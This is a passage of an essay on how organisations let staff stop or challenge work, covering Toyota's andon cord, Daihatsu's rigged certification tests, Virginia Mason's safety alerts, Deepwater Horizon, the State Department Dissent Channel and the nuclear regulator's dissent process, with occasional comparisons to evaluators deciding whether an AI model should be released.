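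NUMMI also promised to cut managers' pay and take back contracted work before it laid anyone off. When weak sales left the plant running below 65 percent of capacity in 1987 and 1988, it kept its shop-floor workers and sent them to training classes. Workers who fear for their jobs have good reason not to pull the cord, because doing so can draw attention to their mistakes.

Some critics attribute the change to the gratitude of workers who had lost their jobs and got them back. Shook replies that if gratitude were enough, successful turnarounds would happen every day. This suggests that gratitude isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much the andon contributed. Adler, who interviewed managers, workers and union critics, gives more weight to workers' role in setting their own standards and to trust between workers and management. He adds that "a single case can neither prove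 nor disprove a theory".

NUMMI's workers also made sacrifices for some of these gains. Everyone Adler spoke to agreed that they were working harder than at GM-Fremont. Under the first contract, the union gave up the right to strike over work standards and over health and safety, and accepted outside arbiters for disputes it could not settle with management. So although workers could stop the line for a bad weld, they could not strike over the pace of the work. By the mid-1990s they were complaining about fewer team meetings and less rotation, and the state's workplace safety agency had issued an order that led to new commitments on ergonomics.

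### Comparisons between plants

Studying many plants can reduce the risk that one unusual factory explains the result. The International Assembly Plant Study began in 1986, when John Krafcik at MIT compared NUMMI, the old GM-Fremont, another GM plant and Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan, adjusting the figures for differences between them. The sample grew to 38 plants within eighteen months, and the study later became a large international project (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012).

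Its researchers found that plants using "lean production", their name for systems like Toyota's, needed fewer hours per car and made fewer defects than mass-production plants. The gap later narrowed in North America. In 1993, Japanese-run plants there averaged 18.2 hours per car and 56 defects per 100 vehicles, compared with 20 hours and 61 defects at plants run by the big three American companies.

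These comparisons measure whole production systems. A plant with andon cords usually also has small inventories, teams, trained leaders and standard instructions for each job, and these features depend on one another. When a plant keeps little inventory, for example, a problem at one station soon halts the next, so workers need a quick way to call for help. To measure the effect of the cord alone, researchers would need otherwise similar plants with and without it. Even that comparison could mislead, because a plant with cords but too few leaders to answer them would be a different system.

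Adler and Robert Cole credited NUMMI's design for its 21 labour hours per car, compared with 40 at Volvo's Uddevalla plant in Sweden. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* published a challenge to the comparison. Researchers who disagree about how to compare whole factories are unlikely to agree on how many of the saved hours to attribute to the andon cord.

### Faults that the cord could not catch

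The andon works only if a worker can see that something is abnormal. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. A worker who fitted such a pedal as instructed would have had no reason to pull the cord, because the fault lay in the design, which others had approved long before the car reached the line.

A later scandal at Daihatsu, Toyota's wholly owned small-car subsidiary, is closer to the problem of releasing an AI model because it concerned approval to sell cars. To get a new car approved in Japan, a carmaker has to show the government that the car meets safety and environmental standards. Government examiners attend some of the tests, but the company runs others itself and submits the results.

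In April 2023, Daihatsu admitted to cheating in side-impact tests after someone reported the cheating to an outside body. Staff had cut notches into the back of the door trim so that it would break without leaving sharp edges. The company appointed an Independent Third-Party Committee of two lawyers and a former transport ministry official to investigate. The committee's summary report, *調査報告書（概要版）* (2023), lists 174 further irregularities. The earliest dated from 1989, and they became more common from 2014. In 143 of them, staff had put false information in the documents.

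Many of the examples involve a lack of time. In some crash tests, a timer set off the airbags because Daihatsu had not yet developed the electronic unit meant to detect the impact. In another test, staff reported a result for the passenger's headrest as the driver's because they had no time to test the driver's side. An examiner's presence did not always prevent cheating. Before one witnessed test in 1998, a tester prepared data from a rehearsal and substituted it for the real measurements.

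The committee mainly blamed an "excessively tight and rigid development schedule", as translated in AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*. Daihatsu prided itself on developing cars quickly and planned each project as though nothing would go wrong. When the design ran late, staff had to make up the time during certification, the last stage. Each crash test also destroyed a car, and the company supplied few cars for testing to save money. Staff outside the test departments assumed every model would pass.

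The testers were not promised the kind of help that comes with pulling the cord. Their managers knew little about certification, so the testers expected no solution from them and kept the problems to themselves. Staff used Daihatsu's internal reporting system 1,968 times between January 2011 and June 2023, but none of those reports pointed to the cheating, apart from some suggestions that touched on its causes. In 2022, the company sent about 60 percent of the cases it investigated back to the department where the problem had arisen.

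Staff asked for more time once, after errors in several applications in 2019 and 2020. The planning and certification departments told a meeting that included top management that the schedule needed to be longer for the test cars to match the cars on sale. Management kept the existing process and added two weeks. The committee relied heavily on interviews and a staff survey, and employees who had cheated had a motive to blame the schedule. But the meeting is evidence that senior managers knew about the strain, although the committee found no sign that they had ordered or knowingly tolerated the cheating.

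Most of the cars seem to have been safe enough to sell. The transport ministry's *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023) lists 142 irregularities in applications for Japan. Daihatsu's own checks found that the vehicles or their stated specifications were sound in 141 of these cases and found a possible breach of the standards in the other. But the ministry had approved the cars without knowing this. It could refuse approval, a power no evaluator of AI models has, but it based its decisions on results that the company could falsify.

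Toyota's responsibility is less clear. The committee's chair said he did not think Toyota was responsible, according to GoAuto (2024), and another member blamed the fact that Daihatsu lacked Toyota's practice of sending managers to see problems for themselves. But Toyota acknowledged in its *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) that the growing number of models it had taken from Daihatsu since 2013 might have been a burden. Toyota later found that it had tested seven of its own models by methods that differed from government standards. So a company can encourage workers to stop the assembly line and still have problems with the tests that decide whether a car may go on sale.

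In January 2024, MLIT's *自動車の型式指定申請に係る違反の是正命令* (2024) required Daihatsu to end a culture that discouraged staff from raising objections with their superiors, and to stop squeezing certification work. Daihatsu had already moved certification out of the development division. For many crash tests since 2013, one department had run the test, written up the result and prepared the document for the government. The committee welcomed the separation but worried that staff in the new departments would keep working together to get cars certified. It recommended separate reporting lines and workplaces, and continued monitoring to see whether the change was real.

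## Does the right to stop work hold up outside Toyota?

Other organisations have copied the right to stop work, with mixed results. It has worked best where someone with authority comes quickly when a worker calls and backs that worker. Elsewhere, workers have formally had the right but rarely used it. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, nobody used it before an explosion that killed 11 people.

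### Two pulls a week at Ford

In *The triumph of lean production*, Schifferes (2007) reported for the BBC that workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week at Toyota's Georgetown plant, but only twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. He blamed Ford's low number on "generations of mistrust" between its workers and managers. He did not say who had counted the pulls, or whether the two plants counted the same thing.

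The Toyota figure may be too low. IndustryWeek's *Toyota Alters Face Of Production* reported that lines at Georgetown commonly stopped hundreds of times a shift. With two shifts a day and a five-day week, 200 stops a shift would come to 2,000 a week, and workers call for help more often than the line stops. But Ford's figure would have to be hundreds of times too low to match Toyota's. The Dearborn plant had about 2,600 employees, who must have run into more than two problems a week.

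Mistrust is only part of the explanation. Jeffrey Liker, whose handbook describes how the andon works, told Lean Blog that Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened and had created team leaders to answer the cord. Ford's finance staff then pointed to a sister plant, Kentucky Truck, which built the same trucks without team leaders. They said they would compare the two plants' output and quality and cut the role if it did not prove its value. Ford later dropped the role, according to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026). Liker believes the system would have worked with more time, but admits he can't prove it.

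A new system would struggle to pass that test. Team leaders cost money from the first day, but workers need time to learn that pulling the cord brings help, and some of the savings appear only when fewer customers return faulty trucks. Relations at the plant were also bad. Labor Notes' *Auto Workers Walk Off Line at Ford's Showcase Truck Plant* reports that about three dozen workers walked out after managers broke a rule on giving notice of overtime, and that 33 of them served a week's suspension.

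It is unclear whether Ford has improved since then. Mark Graban put the question to former Ford executives and specialists for Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026). Most said the culture improved under Alan Mulally, who led the company from 2006 to 2014, but that much of the improvement had since been lost. Almost all the specialists Graban reached had left Ford between 2003 and 2008, so their accounts of the later years are second-hand.

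Graban also read roughly sixty anonymous reviews by workers at Ford plants in three cities. One worker in Louisville wrote in December 2025: "Only numbers matter not quality like they preach. The line doesn't stop." Graban warns that such a small, unsystematic sample can't establish how the plants operate. He found a similar complaint from 2019 at Hino Motors in West Virginia, then a Toyota subsidiary. The reviewer wrote that team leaders there were usually filling in for missing workers and so weren't free to help anyone. If that is accurate, even a company in Toyota's own group can lose the team leader support that makes pulling the cord worthwhile.

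### General Motors after NUMMI

General Motors saw Toyota's methods more closely than Ford did because it co-owned NUMMI. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that GM hoped to use NUMMI as a blueprint for many of its own plants, including one at Van Nuys in Los Angeles. Larry Spiegel, a GM manager who had worked at NUMMI, recalled in Lean Blog's *Lessons from NUMMI's Closing* (2010) that the attempt at Van Nuys failed.

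The workers at Van Nuys had more to lose than those at NUMMI, who had already lost their jobs when Toyota offered them back. Van Nuys stood to lose a quarter of its workforce because a more efficient plant needs fewer people, according to a radio transcript reproduced by Lean Blog (2015). A worker who helped fix problems on the line might therefore have been helping to eliminate a colleague's job. Teamwork also weakened seniority privileges, and many workers complained that GM had not kept its promises about teamwork.

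GM did better at its engine plant in Livonia, Michigan, where Graban was a young engineer in the mid-1990s. A worker told him he wanted to stop the line for quality checks, but management said to keep it running. Spiegel then took over the plant and told 800 employees that management would stop blaming workers. Lean Blog reports that Livonia rose from among the worst plants to the top quarter within a few years. Graban saw this himself, but he thinks such improvements tend to fade when the manager behind them leaves.

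GM did learn something from NUMMI, contrary to the common view. A former GM manager told the Lean Enterprise Institute that he had introduced fixed-position stops and small buffers, and that managers returning from NUMMI made similar changes at virtually every plant they joined. In 1998 GM needed 50 percent more hours than Toyota to build a car. By 2006, according to Schifferes, GM needed 33 hours and Toyota 29. But GM had also cut its American blue-collar workforce by 80 percent since 1985, and hours per car don't show whether workers felt free to stop the line.

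### Patient safety alerts at Virginia Mason

Hospitals have a steeper hierarchy than car plants, and a nurse who objects to a procedure may have to confront a surgeon. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle began its own version of the andon in 2002, after its executives spent two weeks in Japan studying Toyota. Trust was low at the start. In a survey described in Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, most employees believed they would be punished or lose their jobs if they reported their own mistakes.

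The hospital requires all staff to stop any activity that could cause a patient further harm and to report it by phone or online. In *Alert system helps stop error before it harms*, Cathie Furman, the executive in charge of quality, explained that a patient safety specialist responds and launches an investigation at once if patients are at risk. The senior executive for that area must make sure that patients are safe and organise a team to fix the process. Board members are told about alerts, and one said that when something goes wrong, the case stays open until the board agrees to close it.

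Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* describes the hospital's best-known test of the system, in 2005. A nurse saw a doctor depart from the protocol for a procedure and asked him to stop. He refused, and she could not overrule him herself, so she called in an alert. The leader who responded ordered him to stop. The doctor did so but berated the nurse, so she called in a second alert. The leader thanked her and immediately took the doctor off duty while the hospital investigated.

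The right to raise an alert did not prevent a death in the system's early years. In November 2004, a patient, Mary McClinton, died after staff mistakenly gave her an antiseptic. *Hospitals Taking Safety Cues From Manufacturers* (Smerd, 2007) quotes a memo in which the hospital admitted that many people had known of the hazard and of a simple way to prevent it, but none of them had acted to change the process.

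Staff used the system more as time went on. They filed the 50,000th alert in September 2014, an average of roughly 350 a month over twelve years. By the end of 2014, the average had reached 879 a month. Even after a decade of encouragement, only 80 percent of respondents to a 2013 survey said that staff spoke up freely about threats to patients. The number of alerts can't be read as a count of halted procedures, because many alerts concerned problems where there was nothing to stop, such as a loose strip of tape on a staircase.

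The hospital's liability claims fell by 74 percent between May 2005 and May 2015, according to the Virginia Mason Institute, which teaches the hospital's methods to others. The fall is encouraging, but one hospital's record isn't enough to establish that the alerts caused it. The hospital also standardised hundreds of processes, redesigned tubing so that staff could not connect the wrong medicine, and became more open about its errors, and any of these changes could have reduced claims. Claims are also a poor measure of harm, since many injured patients never sue.

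A better test would compare injury rates at several hospitals that introduced alerts at different times. *Washington Health System Scores High in Safety and Quality* reports that Virginia Mason's merged health system has been extending the alerts to its other hospitals, so this comparison may become possible.

### The unused right on the Deepwater Horizon

Oil and gas companies call the right to halt a dangerous job "stop-work authority". Three companies working on the Deepwater Horizon rig had such policies: BP, which was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico; Transocean, which owned the rig; and Halliburton, which cemented the well. Transocean's policy gave every employee "the obligation to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident from occurring".

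A federal panel investigated the disaster, and its 2011 report is available from the offshore safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). Every witness who testified knew about the right to stop work. Nobody used it on the day of the blowout, although the crew encountered numerous anomalies. The panel listed this failure among the contributing causes.

Fear may not have been the main reason the crew didn't stop work. The panel found no evidence that crew members were aware of the anomalies of the last two days. They had carried out a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure in a well to see whether oil or gas can get in, but they mistook the result for a success and so saw no reason to stop. A month earlier, auditors from Lloyd's Register had found a robust safety culture on the rig and strong trust between its crews. But the same audit warned that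 Transocean's crews "don't always know what they don't know".

At least one person, Donald Vidrine, had questions about the test. Vidrine, one of BP's supervisors on the rig, mentioned anomalies in it to Mark Hafle, a BP engineer. The panel judged that Hafle's failure to investigate or resolve them may have contributed to the disaster. Work on the rig continued unless someone decided to stop it, whereas Toyota's line stops if a question is still unresolved when the time runs out.

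The companies also had financial reasons to keep going. Transocean based 60 percent of rig employees' bonuses on cost-related measures and 20 percent on safety. The panel found no evidence that Transocean directly rewarded anyone for putting off maintenance, but thought the bonus scheme created conflicting priorities. BP had overspent its original budget for the well by $58.34 million, according to EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon*, and testimony suggested that cutting costs was part of one manager's performance evaluation.

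### What the law now requires offshore

Since 2013, U.S. regulations have required offshore operators to give all personnel the authority to stop work "without fear of reprisal". The current text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, covers any "imminent risk or danger" that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work can resume when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that there is no danger or that it has passed, and that decision must be recorded in writing. Operators must train new workers in the procedure and review it at every safety meeting.

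The U.S. Chemical Safety Board doubted that this rule would be enough. Its *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) notes that the rule creates the same type of programme that BP and Transocean already had. The Board also objected to the word "imminent". Because offshore safety depends on several barriers, it thought the loss of one critical barrier should justify a stop even if the others still held. This seems right, since a blowout does so much more harm than a delay.

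Accident investigations have also found evidence of why workers keep quiet. In November 2012, an explosion killed several workers on a production platform owned by Black Elk Energy. All 24 people on board worked for contractors, and BSEE's investigators found that fear of losing their jobs had kept them from stopping work. Workers at the Tosco Avon refinery in California, which had a fire in 1999, described pressure not to stop work because of the cost and lost production. Because these accounts come from accidents, they can't show how often the same worries keep people quiet when nothing goes wrong.

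When stopping work is a duty, workers may still face criticism for halting a job, but their employer can also blame them if they let it continue and an accident follows. The Chemical Safety Board warned that some might try not to notice a problem to avoid the choice. Toyota's workers have a similar duty but share the decision with a team leader, whereas a contractor on a rig may have to halt an expensive operation on his own judgement.

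The operator also chooses the person who decides when work can restart. Norway gives more power to safety representatives, whom the workers elect. They can halt work when there is an immediate danger that nothing else can avert, and the work stays stopped until the labour inspectorate decides. The representatives are not liable for the resulting losses. In Britain, two representatives who see an imminent risk can have the matter reported to the regulator, which can prohibit the work until the company has corrected the problem. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wanted the United States to adopt similar protection, although it expected a good safety culture to settle most disputes without the regulator. The Board based its argument on how the rules are designed and did not establish how often regulators have kept work stopped when managers wanted to resume.

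### Conditions for a right that people use

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is whether someone is free to respond to a call. Toyota and Virginia Mason pay people to answer calls, while Ford stopped doing so at Dearborn. Companies can easily mistake paying responders for waste, because the problems they prevent are hard to count.

Responders also have to support the caller against more senior people. Virginia Mason's staff could see from the 2005 case that the hospital would do this. A written promise of no reprisals gives less assurance, especially to contractors, whom a company can decline to hire again. Job security matters for the same reason and may help explain why NUMMI's methods took hold in Fremont but not in Van Nuys.

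Even well-protected workers need to recognise the danger. The Deepwater Horizon's crew misread the test that should have warned them, and a stronger right to stop would not have corrected their reading. A rule that automatically paused work after an unexplained result, until someone independent had explained it, might have helped. AI evaluators face a similar problem when test results are ambiguous.

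Managers at both Toyota and Virginia Mason decide when work resumes, so outside control over the restart does not seem essential. But those managers had chosen to encourage stops and had spent years persuading staff that they meant it. The case for a binding stop is strongest where managers have made no such commitment, or where they may abandon it when a stop becomes expensive.

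## Does the State Department's Dissent Channel change decisions?

The Dissent Channel rarely changes decisions, as far as the public record shows. The Secretary of State's office must reply to dissenting diplomats, but the policy continues while they wait. The messages are secret, so outsiders mostly know about those that leaked, won awards or are decades old.

The channel dates from the Vietnam War. In 1970, about 50 Foreign Service officers signed a letter opposing the American invasion of Cambodia, and the letter leaked to the press. President Richard Nixon wanted to fire them, but the department kept them on. In *The State Department Dissent Channel*, Berndt and Holzer date the right to dissent to a February 1971 reform and the formal channel to April 1972. Berndt is a historian at the department, and Holzer is a diplomat who used to oversee the channel.

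The reformers also hoped to prevent leaks. William Macomber, the official who led them, said "we want to keep it in the house", according to *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of dissent procedures at six federal agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

### From objection to reply

The department's Foreign Affairs Manual contains the channel's rules. Under the version in the State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), the channel was open to U.S. citizens employed by the department and three other foreign affairs agencies, including USAID, which ran American foreign aid. The rules excluded contractors, retired staff and foreign nationals. The last group was large, since embassies hire most of their local staff from the host country. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's “Dissent Channel”* (2017) puts locally employed staff at 50,400,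 about two-thirds of the department's workforce.

A message had to concern substantive foreign policy. *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Bird, 1984), for example, describes an officer in Geneva who used the channel to object to the Reagan administration's blanket opposition to new spending by United Nations bodies. Complaints about management or personnel qualified only if they bore significantly on policy, and reports of fraud or lawbreaking went to the inspector general. Dissenters also had to try ordinary routes first. The Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's in-house advisers on long-term policy, ran the channel and could reject messages that did not meet these conditions.

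No supervisor had to approve a Dissent Channel message. If an author gave one to an ambassador, the ambassador had to send it promptly, even if he disagreed with it. The Policy Planning Staff then immediately sent copies to the Secretary, three other senior officials and the chair of the Open Forum, a staff body that promoted alternative ideas and monitored the channel. The director of Policy Planning had two working days to acknowledge the message and normally 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply, which the Open Forum's chair had to clear.

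The manual banned reprisals, and managers could not mention a dissent unfavourably in an employee's evaluation. The inspector general investigated complaints and recommended action, which could include dismissing the person who had retaliated. But senior officials decided whether to follow that recommendation.

The Congressional Research Service described the same offices and deadlines in 2017. The channel still seems to exist, although its position has weakened since January 2025. Diplomats used it in March 2025, and a State Department rule on public statements, dated September 2026, mentions "the Department's internal dissent channel". But in April 2025 the State Department (2025) replaced the manual's entries for the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum with a note that they were "currently under review". Training for new staff no longer covers the channel, according to a New York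 Times report summarised in Raw Story's *US diplomacy faces 'crisis' as morale plummets under Trump* (2025).

Some of the weakness predates 2025. The Open Forum, which was meant to check the replies, had apparently lapsed by 2022, when the director of Policy Planning told The Foreign Service Journal (2022) that he planned to relaunch it that year.

### About nine messages a year

Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017. The peak was 33 in 1977, under President Jimmy Carter, and POGO attributes part of the surge in those years to one individual. The Congressional Research Service, citing internal sources, reports more than 200 from 1971 to 1995. If both counts cover the same kind of message, diplomats sent about 200 more over the next 22 years, so the rate barely changed.

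The department had about 25,000 American employees in 2017. Nine messages a year would be roughly one for every 2,800 employees, although a single message can have many signers.

Former senior officials told POGO that staff may use the channel so little because they feel free to disagree informally. Berndt and Holzer also point out that most dissent takes place in meetings and ordinary memos. Other diplomats told POGO that the channel is a last resort and carries a stigma, because using it means going over a supervisor's head and can look arrogant. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't tell from the number of messages which matters more.

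### The Blood telegram, 1971

In March 1971, Pakistan's army began killing Bengalis in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, to suppress a separatist movement. Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, urged Washington to condemn the killings publicly. When it did not, his staff sent a collective dissent on 6 April, and Blood added a note endorsing it. Berndt and Holzer count seven signers, while the Congressional Research Service counts 20 besides Blood. The State Department had recognised the right to dissent six weeks earlier but had not yet created the formal channel.

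The staff did not know that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was using Pakistan as a go-between in secret contacts with China (Kopp, *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service*). Secretary of State William Rogers did not know this either, so the message went to someone who could neither change the policy nor explain it properly.

Kissinger believed that the staff had written the telegram to leak it, and Rogers reportedly called it "outrageous". The administration kept its policy and pressed Rogers to bring Blood back to Washington. Blood's career suffered afterward, but Howard Schaffer, another signer, became ambassador to Bangladesh in 1984. The telegram did win support for its view inside the department, and Berndt and Holzer think it helped to create the formal channel.

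### The Bosnia message, 1992

The Congressional Research Service names one dissent that appears to have affected policy, a leaked 1992 message about Bosnia. The message has been "credited as an impetus" to the Dayton Accords, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995.

This is weak evidence that the message changed anything. The Research Service does not say who gave it this credit, what the dissenters asked for, how the department replied or what happened to the dissenters afterwards. The accords came three years later, after the massacre at Srebrenica and a NATO bombing campaign, which both affected the negotiations much more directly. At most, the message may have helped officials who already favoured intervention to make their case.

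### The travel ban, 2017

At the end of January 2017, about 1,000 employees signed a message against President Donald Trump's first travel ban, which covered seven mainly Muslim countries. The draft spread through the department online and leaked before anyone had delivered it. Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, responded that the signers "should either get with the program or they can go".

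A federal judge blocked the ban in early February, which led the administration to issue a revised version in March. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the dissent had changed the policy. As in 1971, the diplomats were writing to a Secretary of State about a decision that the White House controlled.

Bethany Milton, the main author, told POGO she had not experienced retaliation. She believed one other person had, and said that person chose to retire quietly rather than fight it.

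### The Kabul message, 2021

Twenty-three staff members at the American embassy in Kabul warned on 13 July 2021 that the Afghan government could collapse soon after U.S. troops left. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that they had urged the department to begin evacuation flights by 1 August and to speed up the registration of Afghans who qualified for special visas.

On 14 July, the government announced an operation to fly out visa applicants, and the first flight landed in the United States later that month. A message sent the day before the announcement is very unlikely to have caused an operation of that size, though it may have added urgency. Taliban fighters entered Kabul on 15 August, when many thousands of eligible Afghans were still in the country.

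Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, told a Senate committee that he had "factored what I read and heard into my thinking and into my actions". He had more reason than his predecessors to welcome the message, because the diplomats who sent it wanted him to prepare better for the withdrawal from Afghanistan rather than cancel it. But the channel's ordinary timetable of thirty working days would have been far too slow. Counted from 13 July, it ended on 24 August, nine days after Kabul fell.

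In 2023, a House committee subpoenaed the message, and the department eventually let members read it with the signers' names removed. Keeping the names secret protects the signers but makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether the dissent affected their careers.

### Influence without a reversal

Defenders of the channel think reversed decisions are the wrong measure. Berndt and Holzer report that dissents have prompted policy reviews, altered timelines and led managers to ask their staff for other views. They also argue that a failed dissent can influence how leaders approach the same problem years later.

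The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found a few cases in which dissent messages appear to have had some influence. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes objected that overlapping offices for Afghanistan and Pakistan were undermining American diplomacy. His message reached the Secretary and, according to the citation for an award he later received, led the department to reassess its approach to the region. The Obama administration reportedly planned to close the main office he had criticised, and the Trump administration closed it. In 2017 Elzar Camper, a security specialist, proposed a larger role for the department's security bureau in vetting visa applicants. The department's leaders did not engage with his main concerns, but the bureau used some of his recommendations in talks with the National Security Council.

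Both men proposed changes to how the department organised its work, which officials can accept without giving up a policy the President has committed himself to. It is harder to establish whether a message had influence later. Joseph Cassidy challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion. Much later, he heard informally that his memo had merit but "not enough to stop 'the train moving down the tracks'". Officials had apparently taken his argument seriously, but it did not change what they did.

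A dissent can also be worth sending for the record. In March 2025, more than 700 employees signed a message asking Secretary Marco Rubio to stop the dismantling of USAID and unfreeze foreign aid, according to The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*. The administration dismantled the agency anyway. Ten of the message's authors received an award from the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union. A speaker at the ceremony argued that dissent can serve "as a marker" even when it doesn't bring change (USAID Alumni Association, *Rivkin Award Presentation 2025*).

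AFSA's *2025 Awards for Constructive Dissent* (2025) credits the message with prompting inquiries in Congress. But one author said the Secretary had publicly denied the message existed. A secret record does little to prove that staff dissented if the official who received it can deny having it. In this case, the public could contradict him only because someone had given the text to a journalist.

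### What the released files leave out

The department treats dissents less than 25 years old as exempt from freedom of information requests. It published a batch of older messages and replies in 2018, after a lawsuit by the National Security Archive, a nonprofit that collects declassified documents. According to Berndt and Holzer, every message in that release is now at least 35 years old. They add that recent dissents have led to new policies, but the files that could confirm this remain classified.

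For more recent decades, the public evidence comes from leaks and award citations. Leaked messages tend to have many signers and to concern bitterly disputed policies, on which presidents rarely back down. Awards tend to go to dissenters whom their colleagues admire, and the citations are often generous about what a dissent achieved. A successful message about a minor sanctions decision, for example, would probably appear in neither. The success rate among known cases may therefore be higher or lower than the rate for all 404.

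Secrecy has also kept dissents from Congress. Thomas Boyatt, who led the department's work on Cyprus during the Turkish invasion of 1974, wrote a dissent criticising American policy there. When a House committee subpoenaed it the next year, Secretary of State Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept an "amalgamation" of several memos instead. Boyatt said that the Policy Planning Staff had cut up his memo and mixed it with other text to disguise it. The department did not release the original for more than 30 years.

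The department does not publish the number of messages it receives each year, their general subjects or how long it takes to reply, though it could do so without exposing anyone. POGO could not establish whether the department collects all of this information.

### Reprisals and the fear of them

The ban on reprisals has not always protected dissenters. In 1978, a State Department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, for sending messages that criticised the Australian government. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file, but he had already been pushed into retirement. The ambassador received no penalty and stayed in office for another three years.

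In 1994, Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, retaliated against two subordinates. They had used the channel to oppose a visa she supported for the president of Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Provisional IRA. The inspector general confirmed the retaliation. The Secretary of State formally reprimanded Smith, a sister of President John F. Kennedy, but she kept her post.

There are two confirmed cases of retaliation in half a century, but nobody has a reliable total because the inspector general's office does not track whether a retaliation complaint involves the channel. The inspector general told POGO that investigators had not substantiated the two most recent formal complaints, from 2014 and 2015. Subtle reprisals are also hard to prove. The Foreign Service dismisses officers who go too long without promotion, and promotion depends partly on getting good assignments. Officers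 describe the assignment process as opaque and subjective, and a manager can harm a dissenter's career by preferring someone else for a post, without mentioning the dissent. Cassidy advised a colleague not to use the channel unless "this is the issue of her career".

Federal law may offer little protection to employees who use the channel. The Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, told the Project On Government Oversight that no case had tested whether federal law covers use of a dissent channel.

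Diplomats have had more to fear since 2025. The department now rates employees on their "fidelity" to the administration, according to AFSA's *At the Breaking Point* (2025). In AFSA's survey of more than 2,100 members, 77 percent called the new rating a moderate or major concern. The members who responded may have been unhappier than their colleagues, and AFSA opposes many of the administration's changes. Still, a manager forbidden to mark an employee down for dissent could now mark that employee down for a lack of fidelity.

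In October, The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, asked the State Department's inspector general to investigate news reports that officials had asked candidates for promotion how they voted (*The Steady State Asks State Department Office of Inspector General to Investigate*, 2026). The department denies those reports.

### Crowds, leaks and complaints outside the rules

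Kopp, a former diplomat, blames some of the channel's troubles on its users. Its designers meant it for an individual who knew an issue well and could not get a view through ordinary routes. He argues that a message with 1,000 signatures is sure to leak and then becomes a political statement aimed at the public. Officials who expect a dissent to leak have less reason to answer it frankly, and may distrust the next author too.

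This argument has force, but discretion hasn't reliably given dissenters more influence. Boyatt refused to give his memo to Congress or the press because he feared it would turn managers against later dissenters. He wrote after retiring that the decision had "haunted" him. By contrast, a 2016 message from 51 diplomats urging more military pressure on the Syrian government leaked in draft. Secretary John Kerry still met several of the diplomats and took up their arguments, though the policy stayed the same. If officials answer private objections only by restating policy, some dissenters will be tempted to object publicly.

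Staff have also used the channel for matters other than foreign policy. Some early messages concerned waste, fraud or poor management, and in the 1990s a fairly high share dealt with proposals to reorganise the department. As other routes for such complaints developed, the department limited the channel to policy. This saves senior officials from answering every workplace grievance, but it excludes some serious problems. Carrie Muntean, a senior diplomat, gathered complaints about the department abruptly removing senior staff from their posts. She had to circulate her proposals in her own paper because the channel did not cover them.

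### How the nuclear regulator settles a disagreement

POGO distinguishes between procedures that report dissent and procedures that resolve it. The State Department's channel is only meant to make senior officials aware of an objection. A resolution procedure requires someone to investigate the disagreement and reach a conclusion. POGO also reviewed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, USAID, the Energy Department, NASA and the drug evaluation centre of the Food and Drug Administration. It found resolution procedures mostly where disputes were technical, and engineering claims are easier to check than claims about what the United States owes another country.

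The clearest example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Differing Professional Opinion process, which began in 1980, a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. Any employee or contractor can use it to challenge a final decision, usually after trying to settle the matter informally. A programme manager sets up a panel of at least three people. Where possible, the panel members have relevant expertise and work outside the chains of command of those involved, and one member should come from a list the dissenter supplies.

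The panel first writes a summary of the issues, which everyone signs so that neither side can change the question later. It then examines documents, interviews staff and reports to both the dissenter and a senior manager, who decides what to do. The dissenter can appeal that decision to the agency's top career official. At the end, the dissenter can ask the agency to publish the file, with or without their name.

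Suppose an engineer thinks the agency approved a pump on the basis of a faulty test. At the State Department, someone with a comparable objection might receive a letter explaining why the policy is sound. At the nuclear regulator, people who had no part in the approval would examine the test and report their findings in writing. The engineer has no veto, because the manager could still reject those findings, but the manager would then be disagreeing with an expert report that the public may later read.

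POGO considers resolution procedures much more likely to produce identifiable changes. But its review describes few public successes at any of the agencies, so it bases this judgment more on how the procedures work than on a count of outcomes.

The process is also slow. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120. In one survey, every dissenter who responded reported at least some negative consequences from using the channel. Employees filed only slightly more than three cases a year from 2010 to 2018.

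Staff more often used a simpler procedure, the Non-Concurrence Process, which the agency added in 2006 for objections raised while a decision is still open. It received almost 15 cases a year over the same period. An AI evaluator who objects to a release would need something closer to this procedure, because a panel that took 200 days might report on a model that the company had already replaced.

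## How do clinical trial committees decide that a trial should stop?

Several times during a trial, a data monitoring committee compares the interim results with the stopping boundary, weighs what else it knows about the treatment, and recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can order a stop that the sponsor cannot lift, but it does not normally see the interim results.

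### Why outsiders watch the results

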